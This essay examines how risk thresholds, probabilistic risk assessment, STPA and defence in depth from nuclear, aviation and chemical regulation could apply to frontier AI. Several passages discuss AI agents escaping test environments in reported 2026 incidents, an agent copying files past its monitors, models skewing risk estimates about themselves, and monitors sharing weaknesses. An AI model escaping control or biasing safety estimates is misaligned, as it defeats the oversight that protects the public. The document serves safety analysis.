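A plant that might kill its neighbours one at a time and a plant that might kill them all at once can pose the same risk to each person, so regulators set separate limits for large accidents. They usually plot how often an accident might kill N or more people against N, the number of deaths.

HSE based its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths on a judgement about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people live around large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. Other governments have set very different limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite a survey of regulators in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year, for moving dangerous goods in Britain, to one in 100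 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. The limits seem to depend more on local habit and on what each industry could achieve than on the value of a life, which can't explain a 100,000-fold gap.

The harm people fear most from AGI is the death of everyone, roughly 8 billion people. To see what HSE's criterion would imply, one can extend it in proportion, so that an accident twice as deadly must be half as likely. IGEM, a British professional body for gas engineers, publishes a line of this kind, on which the highest tolerable yearly frequency is 0.01 divided by the number of deaths. It notes that the line has "no specific provenance". For 50 deaths the formula gives 1 in 5,000. For 8 billion it gives

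0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125,

or 1.25 in a trillion a year. That is once in 800 billion years. The extension is plain arithmetic for the sake of illustration, and HSE does not propose it. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and doubts whether it holds even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

No test could show that a developer met this limit. Even if no catastrophe occurred, it would take about 2.4 trillion years of observation, roughly 170 times the age of the universe, to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. A calculation could not show this either, because the chance of a mistake in it would be far greater than one in a trillion. The limit is arguably also too high, because it treats the end of humanity as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

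Taken literally, then, the criterion forbids any project that might cause human extinction, unless someone can prove that it won't. The exact limit makes no difference, because one a thousand times looser would forbid the same projects. No evidence could ever satisfy such a limit, so it amounts to a ban, and people who support it should argue for it as one. HSE leaves room for bans by accepting that society may reject some consequences as too extreme, however unlikely they are. British law has also banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967, because controlling exposure to it is so difficult.

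Numbers are more useful for less extreme claims. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public applies without extrapolation. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. A developer whose leaders believed that estimate would exceed HSE's individual limit, even though the limit is 80 million times looser than 1.25 in a trillion.

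### Why developers limit capabilities instead

A developer can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but it can't measure the chance that somebody will use the model next year to shut down a hospital. According to Koessler and colleagues, risk estimates are so unreliable because past incidents are few, the worst events are rare or unforeseen, and nobody understands well why models fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a developer that has to stay below a fixed risk threshold can usually find a defensible estimate that is low enough.

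Capability thresholds are clearer, but they cover only the hazard. A biology threshold and a hacking threshold may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will accept an added chance of 1 in 100,000 a year that AI causes a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths. Analysts estimate that one group attempts such an attack every ten years and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A model that doubled the group's chance of success would add 1 in 10,000 per attempt, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the most the government will accept. Specialists then work out what a model would have to be able to do to double the group's chance, and that becomes the capability threshold. The developer then mainly tests for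 that capability.

If groups actually attempt an attack every year, the threshold is ten times too loose. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform the decision without settling it. A developer that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. They also suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, which makes it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate toward the result they want.

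A regulator also has to decide how many dangers one threshold covers. American rules for rocket launches used to limit the risk from each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. The Federal Aviation Administration later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the sum of the old limits. An AI regulator that set ten separate limits without adding them up could permit ten times the risk it intended.

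Campos and colleagues propose thresholds that pair a "key risk indicator", which measures the danger, with a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. The first might be a score on a test of hacking skill, and the second the number of times a month that users get round the model's restrictions. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The tolerated risk and the score together determine the required safeguard. If the developer can't provide it, development has to stop.

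Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet establish such links reliably. The pairing is still useful because the developer must commit in advance to a particular safeguard for a particular capability. Their numbers only illustrate the format and would make poor policy. Another example allows a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, or 41% over five years.

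The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the closest thing to an official standard for acceptable risk. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, and justify how they use these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model, the model improves afterwards or the safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

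The requirement for a margin is sensible, since all three of those things happen. But the Code lets the company decide how large the margin is, and there is no obvious way to check whether it is large enough. Capability tiers have no unit comparable to the tonnes that let an engineer design a bridge for twice the expected load.

### How small increases add up

Many developers and researchers prefer to judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount by which it increases a risk that already exists. This is reasonable because people attacked computer networks before language models existed, and withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided it is measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths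 from sharks. For a new danger, such as a model escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

The result depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. The baseline could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or a world that also includes the developer's own last release. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 1% a year without AI, and every developer may release a model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk at that moment. Suppose also that five developers each release four models a year, each adding exactly the permitted amount.

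| Models released | Yearly chance of a major attack | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 (one year) | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 40 (two years) | 5.0% | 0.1 points | 4.0 points |

After two years the risk is five times what it was, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Real increases would be less regular, and better defences might offset some of them, but the rule does not ensure that they do. The French railway rule is stricter because it allows no increase from one system to the next.

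Developers could make the problem worse by counting models that rivals have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. If the total increase since the start could not exceed 0.5 points, the sixth model in the example would need better safeguards before release. But the first five models would have used up everyone's allowance, and if one developer had released three of them, its competitors would reasonably object. Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. Dividing such a budget among competing companies would require somebody with authority over all of them.

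### Who may accept a risk for other people

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they meet it. In AI, the companies mostly do both. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even if the developer never states one. Outsiders can rarely work out this unstated tolerance.

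Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to have them estimate the risk but not to let them decide how much risk other people should bear. That decision takes no expertise in machine learning, and developers have a financial interest in setting the limit too high. Both Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set it. But whoever estimates the risk can often determine the outcome, so the regulator also needs someone independent to check the estimates.

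Regulators in turn take their limits from public decisions. ONR traces several of its numerical targets to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements. Political pressure can also change these limits. The Taskforce called for a revised tolerability of risk, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR's consultation document (2026) proposes replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators" and renaming the boundary of the broadly acceptable band. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final text in December (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026). Opponents could at least read the draft and object before it took effect, whereas an AI developer can revise its own framework without asking anyone.

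The public doesn't judge risks by probability alone. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, British ministers asked for views on licensing companies that run adventure activities. The consultation paper acknowledged that deaths were rare and that licensing was normally for much more dangerous work. People still wanted licensing. HSE took this to mean that society expects an especially high standard of care from organisations that look after the young. So a regulator has to ask the public what risk from AI it would accept, and can't simply work this out from the risks people already run.

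How much risk is acceptable also depends on consent. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for a worker as for a member of the public who has a risk "imposed" on them for society's benefit. The worker took the job, is paid for it and can resign. People at risk from AGI did not agree to that risk, and they can't move away from it as they could from a chemical plant.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single objector could have blocked the electricity supply. HSE estimates that electricity carries a yearly risk of death of about one in a million, but it saves many more lives than it takes. A majority vote would give too little protection, because most people might accept a danger that falls on a few others. HSE deals with this by limiting the risk to any individual, however much everyone else would gain.

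The risk of human extinction is unusual because it falls on the majority too, which removes some of the unfairness. But the gains would still be uneven, with the developers' shareholders probably gaining most. Future generations are also exposed. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) requires adequate protection for people "present and future", but people who don't exist yet can't be consulted.

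The AI laws passed so far don't settle how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths or amount of damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of one, which a risk threshold also needs. For an accident that kills 50 people, HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would be an obvious starting point. Regulators would still have to justify choosing it, since it was based on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, which are not much like data centres. They would also be deciding for people who never elected them, because a catastrophe that began in the United States or the EU could kill people anywhere, and the two together have only about a tenth of the world's population.

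## Hazard analysis and the calculation of risk

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people is useful only if someone can estimate how likely such an accident is. Most sites have never had one, so engineers can't estimate its likelihood by counting past accidents. Instead, they break the accident into smaller events, estimate the chance of each and combine the results, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA depends on a hazard analysis, which looks for the ways the accident could happen.

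### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is a loss of cooling water at a reactor where two pumps feed a single valve. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. Suppose also that each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the valve brings the chance of losing cooling to about 2 in 10,000. The valve therefore contributes as much to the risk as the two pumps together, although it fails a hundred times less often than either pump.

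An event tree starts from an initial failure and traces what could follow. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The tree forks according to whether the cooling starts, and again according to whether the containment building holds. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines event trees with fault trees, which can supply the probability at each fork. If a fault tree gives a probability of 0.0002 that the cooling fails to start, the core overheats 0.001 × 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5 million years. If the containment then fails one time in ten, radioactive material escapes once in 50 million years.

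Engineers can base such a figure on the service records of parts, as they do with aircraft. But the calculation gives a probability of zero to any failure path that nobody drew, and two pumps that share a power supply will fail together more often than 1 time in 10,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two American reactors for the study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation and that most melts would kill few people or nobody. According to the executive summary, a hundred reactors together had roughly a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people,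 about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so.

The notes to the study's charts put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five either way. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but judged that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

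One core melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. With Three Mile Island, that makes five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 4,000, which is five times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American ones and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima once leaves three accidents where the estimate implies one. Even if the estimate were right for every reactor in the world, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but does not quite prove it.

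The study's trees, which traced how accidents could happen, proved more reliable than its estimate of total risk. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling. The study had already found that small leaks and operators' mistakes accounted for much of the risk. After the accident, regulators relied more on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

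### Looking for unsafe control instead of broken parts

The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island worked until the operators cut it back, so an analysis of broken parts would have missed an important cause. Nancy Leveson, also at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back to them. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller

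- fails to take it
- takes it when it is unsafe
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long

The last step is to look for reasons why a controller might do any of these, such as a misleading gauge.

Suppose a developer's monitoring team can suspend an AI agent during training. The team might fail to suspend the agent when it leaves its permitted network, suspend it only after it has copied files elsewhere, or restart it before anyone understands what happened. This could happen because an alert goes to an inbox nobody reads at weekends. In each case, every component works as its designer intended. The analysis produces a list of things to fix but no probability, so it can't show that a developer has met a risk threshold.

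Simon Mylius applied the method to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, listed unsafe control actions and traced the causes of some of them. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis might miss. His desk exercise is evidence that the method can be applied to such systems, but it did not test whether developers who use it have fewer incidents. Ziosi and colleagues judged in April 2026 that the use of established hazard analysis on frontier AI was still "comparatively limited".

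STPA is one of ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett selected for AGI developers in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). They started with an international standard on risk assessment and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then dropped any that deal only with business risks, hardware reliability or people's performance on routine tasks.

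| Technique | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories, which can reveal missing ones | Strong |
| Delphi technique | Collecting and combining expert forecasts | Strong |
| Risk matrix | Placing risks on a grid of likelihood and consequence | Strong |
| Scenario analysis | Imagining future developments and looking for risks in them | Moderate |
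| Fishbone method | Asking repeatedly how a harm might come about | Moderate |
| Causal mapping | Charting causes and consequences, with their interactions | Moderate |
| Bow tie analysis | Drawing a risk's causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Moderate |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asking experts how events affect each other's likelihood | Weak |
| STPA | Looking for ways in which controls may not work as intended | Weak |
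| Checklists | Putting standard questions to people who make routine decisions | Weak |

Fault trees and event trees are not on the list. Koessler and Schuett think these methods may be too simplistic on their own for AI catastrophes, which would involve economics and politics as well as failed components. They also say that developers who use all ten techniques still need to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The weak recommendation for STPA looks too cautious after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got out of environments that their developers thought they controlled.

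### How a little help at every step adds up

An event tree can describe an attack as well as an accident. Suppose that criminals who want to hold a company's files to ransom have to get into its network, run their own code there, gain wider access and encrypt the files. They make 200 attempts a year, and the four steps succeed with chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. That gives

200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4

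successful attacks a year. If AI multiplies each chance by 1.3, the result is

200 × 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.39 × 0.26 ≈ 6.9.

If the chance of success at each of four steps rises by a factor of 1.3, the number of successful attacks almost triples, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.9. A developer that tested its model on one step at a time could dismiss each improvement as minor. Steps that already succeed nearly always add little to the increase, since a 0.9 chance of success can rise by a factor of at most 1.11.

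This multiplication is correct if each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If the figures are averages over all attempts, it is correct only when the steps are independent. The steps often aren't independent, because a company with an unprotected server probably has poor backups too. The next table keeps the same average chance at each step and changes only how the steps are related.

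| Assumption | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All steps are independent | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Half the targets are weak (every chance 1.5 times the average) and half are strong (every chance half the average) | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| Anyone who can pass the hardest step passes all of them | 40 | 52 |
| Steps are independent, but AI either multiplies every chance by 1.6 or doesn't help at all, with equal probability | 2.4 | 9.1 |

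In this example, correlation matters more than AI does. If success depends only on the hardest step, there are 40 successes a year instead of 2.4, and AI adds only 30%, because help with the other steps makes no difference. The 9.1 in the last row is the average of two very different possibilities, 2.4 and 15.7.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that the quantities in them are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling such links properly is laborious, since even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

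### Nine models of AI-assisted attack

The most developed attempt to do this calculation with real data comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
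5. Ask experts how each score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity at random from the experts' ranges, many thousands of times, to get a distribution for the total.

The aim is to make statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A regulator could compare such an estimate directly with a risk threshold, which is impossible with a benchmark score alone.

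A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by lone amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. The expected damage per year is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

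One estimate of the damage from ransomware attacks on small firms starts from 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The total is $102 million a year without AI. Even this baseline involves a good deal of guesswork. The damage per attack includes $165,000 for the ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Two of the sources used support the 30%, but a survey suggests that more than half of victims pay. The success rate is even harder to estimate because criminals publish little about their failures.

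Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. They assumed that the best AI available in October 2025 could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. They then needed experts to work out what such scores mean for crime.

#### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation collects people's judgements through a fixed procedure meant to limit their biases. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each quantity and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A single scenario could require 50 such estimates from each person.

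The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could do the easiest task or the hardest.

This takes weeks or months, so the human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.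 This discrepancy is serious, and nobody knows whether the human experts were right either.

#### What they found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk, most of all for phishing. No single factor, such as more attackers or better success rates, explained the increases across scenarios. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the highest values and lowered the average, so some of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of the method.

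For ransomware attacks on small firms, the most likely damage based on the simulated experts' answers was $103 million a year with late-2025 AI, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the figure was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The similarity between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is the product of four best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

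Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the 200-fold range seems too wide to support such decisions. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which both raise the estimates. They also cover only nine kinds of attack, which lowers the total. The AI that the researchers call current is now a year old, and OpenAI has since released a model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity.

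#### Who should supply the numbers

Jackson and colleagues discussed this question with 22 experts at a workshop and published the results in September 2026. People who know both AI and a field such as virology or hacking would give the best estimates, but very few exist. Forecasters with good records on general questions can sometimes match specialists, but nobody has established that they can judge how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

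Simulated experts are inexpensive and always available, but using them is circular because an AI system would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the estimates and skew them. Simulated experts are still useful for finding out which quantities matter most, so that the few human experts can focus on those. Their estimates should not be used to decide whether a model is below a risk threshold.

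### Bands and networks

PRA for reactors depends on failure rates for pumps and valves, and a neural network has no parts of that kind. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore replace the list of components with a list of the system's aspects: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor looks for hazards in each aspect, whether they come from the system's incompetence or its competence, then traces the pathways between system and harm in both directions.

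For each pathway, the assessor rates likelihood and severity in bands rather than exact figures, and records the evidence and assumptions. The likelihood is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse leads to harm. A workbook turns the results into a report card.

Murray and colleagues object that such a systematic search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Bands can also hide increases in risk. If one band runs from 1 to 10 successful attacks a year, the rise from 2.4 to 6.9 in the example above doesn't change the rating. Bands that wide suit estimates that might be wrong by a factor of ten, but a series of new models could each add to the risk for some time before the rating on the report card changed.

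A Bayesian network handles correlation better. It is a diagram in which the chance of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The table's row with weak and strong targets is a very small Bayesian network, in which the quality of the target's defences affects all four steps. SaferAI's nine models are also Bayesian networks, although each covers a single type of attack.

An earlier paper by Jackson and others, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), proposes a network that covers the wider contest between attackers and defenders. Its output would be the probability that a cyber threat has crossed a threshold, which could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. Because the network includes defences, it could also estimate how much a new safeguard would help.

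If a yes-or-no variable in a Bayesian network depends on five others of the same kind, experts must give a probability for each of 32 combinations, or 1,024 if it depends on ten. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other. That is a large omission for cybersecurity, where this happens all the time.

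### Misuse is easier to model than loss of control

Well-known kinds of misuse meet some of the conditions for borrowing risk management methods from hazardous industries. MITRE ATT&CK lists the steps attackers follow, insurers and police have some data on past crimes, and the damage from a single ransomware attack has a limit. However, attackers can change their tactics, which would make these records less reliable.

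Loss of control meets hardly any of these conditions. Jackson and colleagues note that it has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK and no historical catastrophe. The risk is also hard to calculate, because SaferAI's method estimates how much AI raises an existing risk, and the baseline for loss of control is zero. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with cyberattacks. Amateur hackers have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, so an expert would have to estimate the number of future attempts without any past ones as a guide. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control but has tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

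The break-ins of 2026 make the risk slightly easier to estimate, because an analyst could now draw an event tree for an AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers. OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope would give a rough probability for one branch. But nobody has observed the later steps between such a break-in and a catastrophe. Unlike a pump, a system that works against its safeguards could also look for a path that the analyst left out. Britain's nuclear regulator avoids numerical estimates in security decisions for the same reason. STPA is a better choice for loss of control because it needs no failure rates, although it too finds only the failures that the analysts think to ask about.

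### The case for models that nobody quite believes

Supporters of these methods reply that building a risk model is worthwhile even if nobody trusts the final number. The developer has to say exactly how a capability would lead to harm, which exposes steps that no test covers and bottlenecks that AI might remove. Numerical predictions are also easier to test than vague ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, the model needs correcting, whereas almost any outcome fits a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". Publishing the figures also lets experts see which step they disagree about.

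Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different estimates of damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. A developer with a limited budget may need only the ranking. Three Mile Island supports this reply, because the Reactor Safety Study had identified the right weaknesses even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

The reply works for choosing safeguards, except that their ranking can depend on correlations that most models leave out. In the four-step example, if the steps are independent, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the number of successful attacks. If the outcome depends only on the hardest step, halving the chance of success at the easiest one, from 0.5 to 0.25, doesn't reduce that number.

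Risk calculation works less well for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Workshop participants pointed out that many current methods may give only a lower bound, since they cover a fraction of the ways in which harm could happen. Showing that a risk is below a threshold requires an upper bound. Even if the pathways a developer has modelled add up to less than the threshold, the ones it hasn't modelled could push the total risk above it.

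No one can check the total against experience, as insurers check their flood models against flood records, but researchers can check parts of a model. In an uplift study, for example, they give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much better those novices do at a single task. A regulator could require such studies for the steps that most affect the result, and use the rest of the calculation as a guide to what to test next.

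The models would also need frequent updating. Participants generally wanted updates when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. A panel of experts could take as long to finish its estimates as a developer takes to release its next AI model. SaferAI's use of benchmarks is meant to avoid this delay, because a new AI model needs only a new score and the experts' earlier answers still apply. This stops working once AI models can do every task in the benchmark, because the score can't rise further even if the danger does.

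## Layered safeguards and the organisations that run them

A risk calculation covers only the failures that somebody thought of, so engineers in hazardous industries also use defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm. Most reactors hold their radioactive fuel in ceramic pellets inside metal tubes, which are inside a steel vessel within a concrete building. The International Atomic Energy Agency extends the idea beyond physical barriers to five levels of defence, from preventing faults to protecting people nearby after a radioactive release.

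An extra layer can stop an accident that nobody foresaw, as long as whatever defeated the other layers doesn't defeat that one too.

### When layers share a weakness

Suppose three layers of safeguards each fail 1 in every 100 times they are needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose 5% of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, meaning they have a cause that disables all three layers, such as a power cut. The chance of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Joint failure is then about 500 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently, although each layer is as reliable as before.

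| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 2,000 |

Adding layers beyond the second hardly helps. Halving the shared causes to 2.5% would help much more, since three layers would fail together about once in 4,000 demands. At Fukushima, the tsunami left only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators working, because many of the generators and their switchgear were in places that flooded.

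Nuclear engineers estimate the shared fraction from records of parts that failed together. AI developers have no such records, but they can list what their safeguards have in common:

- A developer may use one model to monitor another from the same family, and a message that misleads one may mislead both.
- If a kind of attack was missing from the data used to train both the model and its filter, neither may recognise it.
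- The same staff may design a safeguard and the test of that safeguard, and overlook the same thing twice.
- A launch deadline can cut short the testing, the review and the repairs all at once.

The table also assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can use it on every attempt, and AI agents make many attempts. If 20,000 agents each tested the three layers once, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.02 if the layers were independent and 10 with the 5% overlap.

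### Whether good management can prevent accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that no organisation could cope with both, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise and tight coupling requires strict central control. Extra safeguards may increase the risk by adding complexity. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve aviation and chemical plants.

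In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Aircraft carriers launch and land jets on a crowded deck, often at night and with very young crews, yet have few serious accidents. The group credited this to habits that other organisations could learn. Crews rehearse constantly and check one another's work, whoever knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor can halt landings if the deck isn't clear. Their view became known as high-reliability theory.

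Both sides have a problem with evidence. Perrow gave no accident rate, so decades without a disaster can't refute his theory. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records, which leaves out any that had the same habits and failed anyway. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His results favour Perrow, because he found more close calls than he had expected and officials had often played down their mistakes.

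Perrow's theory predicts that a frontier developer will have accidents in which harmless-looking features interact, possibly through a safeguard, and that better management won't prevent them all. High-reliability theory predicts that warnings will come first, and that a developer can usually avoid the accident if it looks for them and is willing to stop. AI development is complex, but it is less tightly coupled than a reactor, whose fuel can melt after shutdown if cooling fails, because a developer can usually switch off a test. However, a developer's models change every few months, so its staff have much less chance to build up reliable habits than aircraft carrier crews, who perform the same operations thousands of times.

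### Lines of defence, incident reports and peer inspection

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The managers who take a risk must control it, a separate risk department sets limits and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. At an AI developer, a research team would control the risks of its own experiments, a risk office could stop the experiments, and auditors would check whether it ever did so. This is a form of defence in depth, so it too can suffer common-cause failures. If everyone answers to a chief executive who wants to launch next week, all three groups may fail at once. Banks had such systems before the crisis of 2007–9, but many risk departments were too weak to overrule profitable traders.

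Aviation has a system for learning from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes the names, so pilots don't have to confess to the agency that can punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. People call this no-blame reporting, although it excludes crimes and accidents.

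Incident reporting relies on whoever made the mistake knowing about it and being able to describe it. An AI developer may not know what its agents did, so incident reporting would work only as well as the developer's monitoring.

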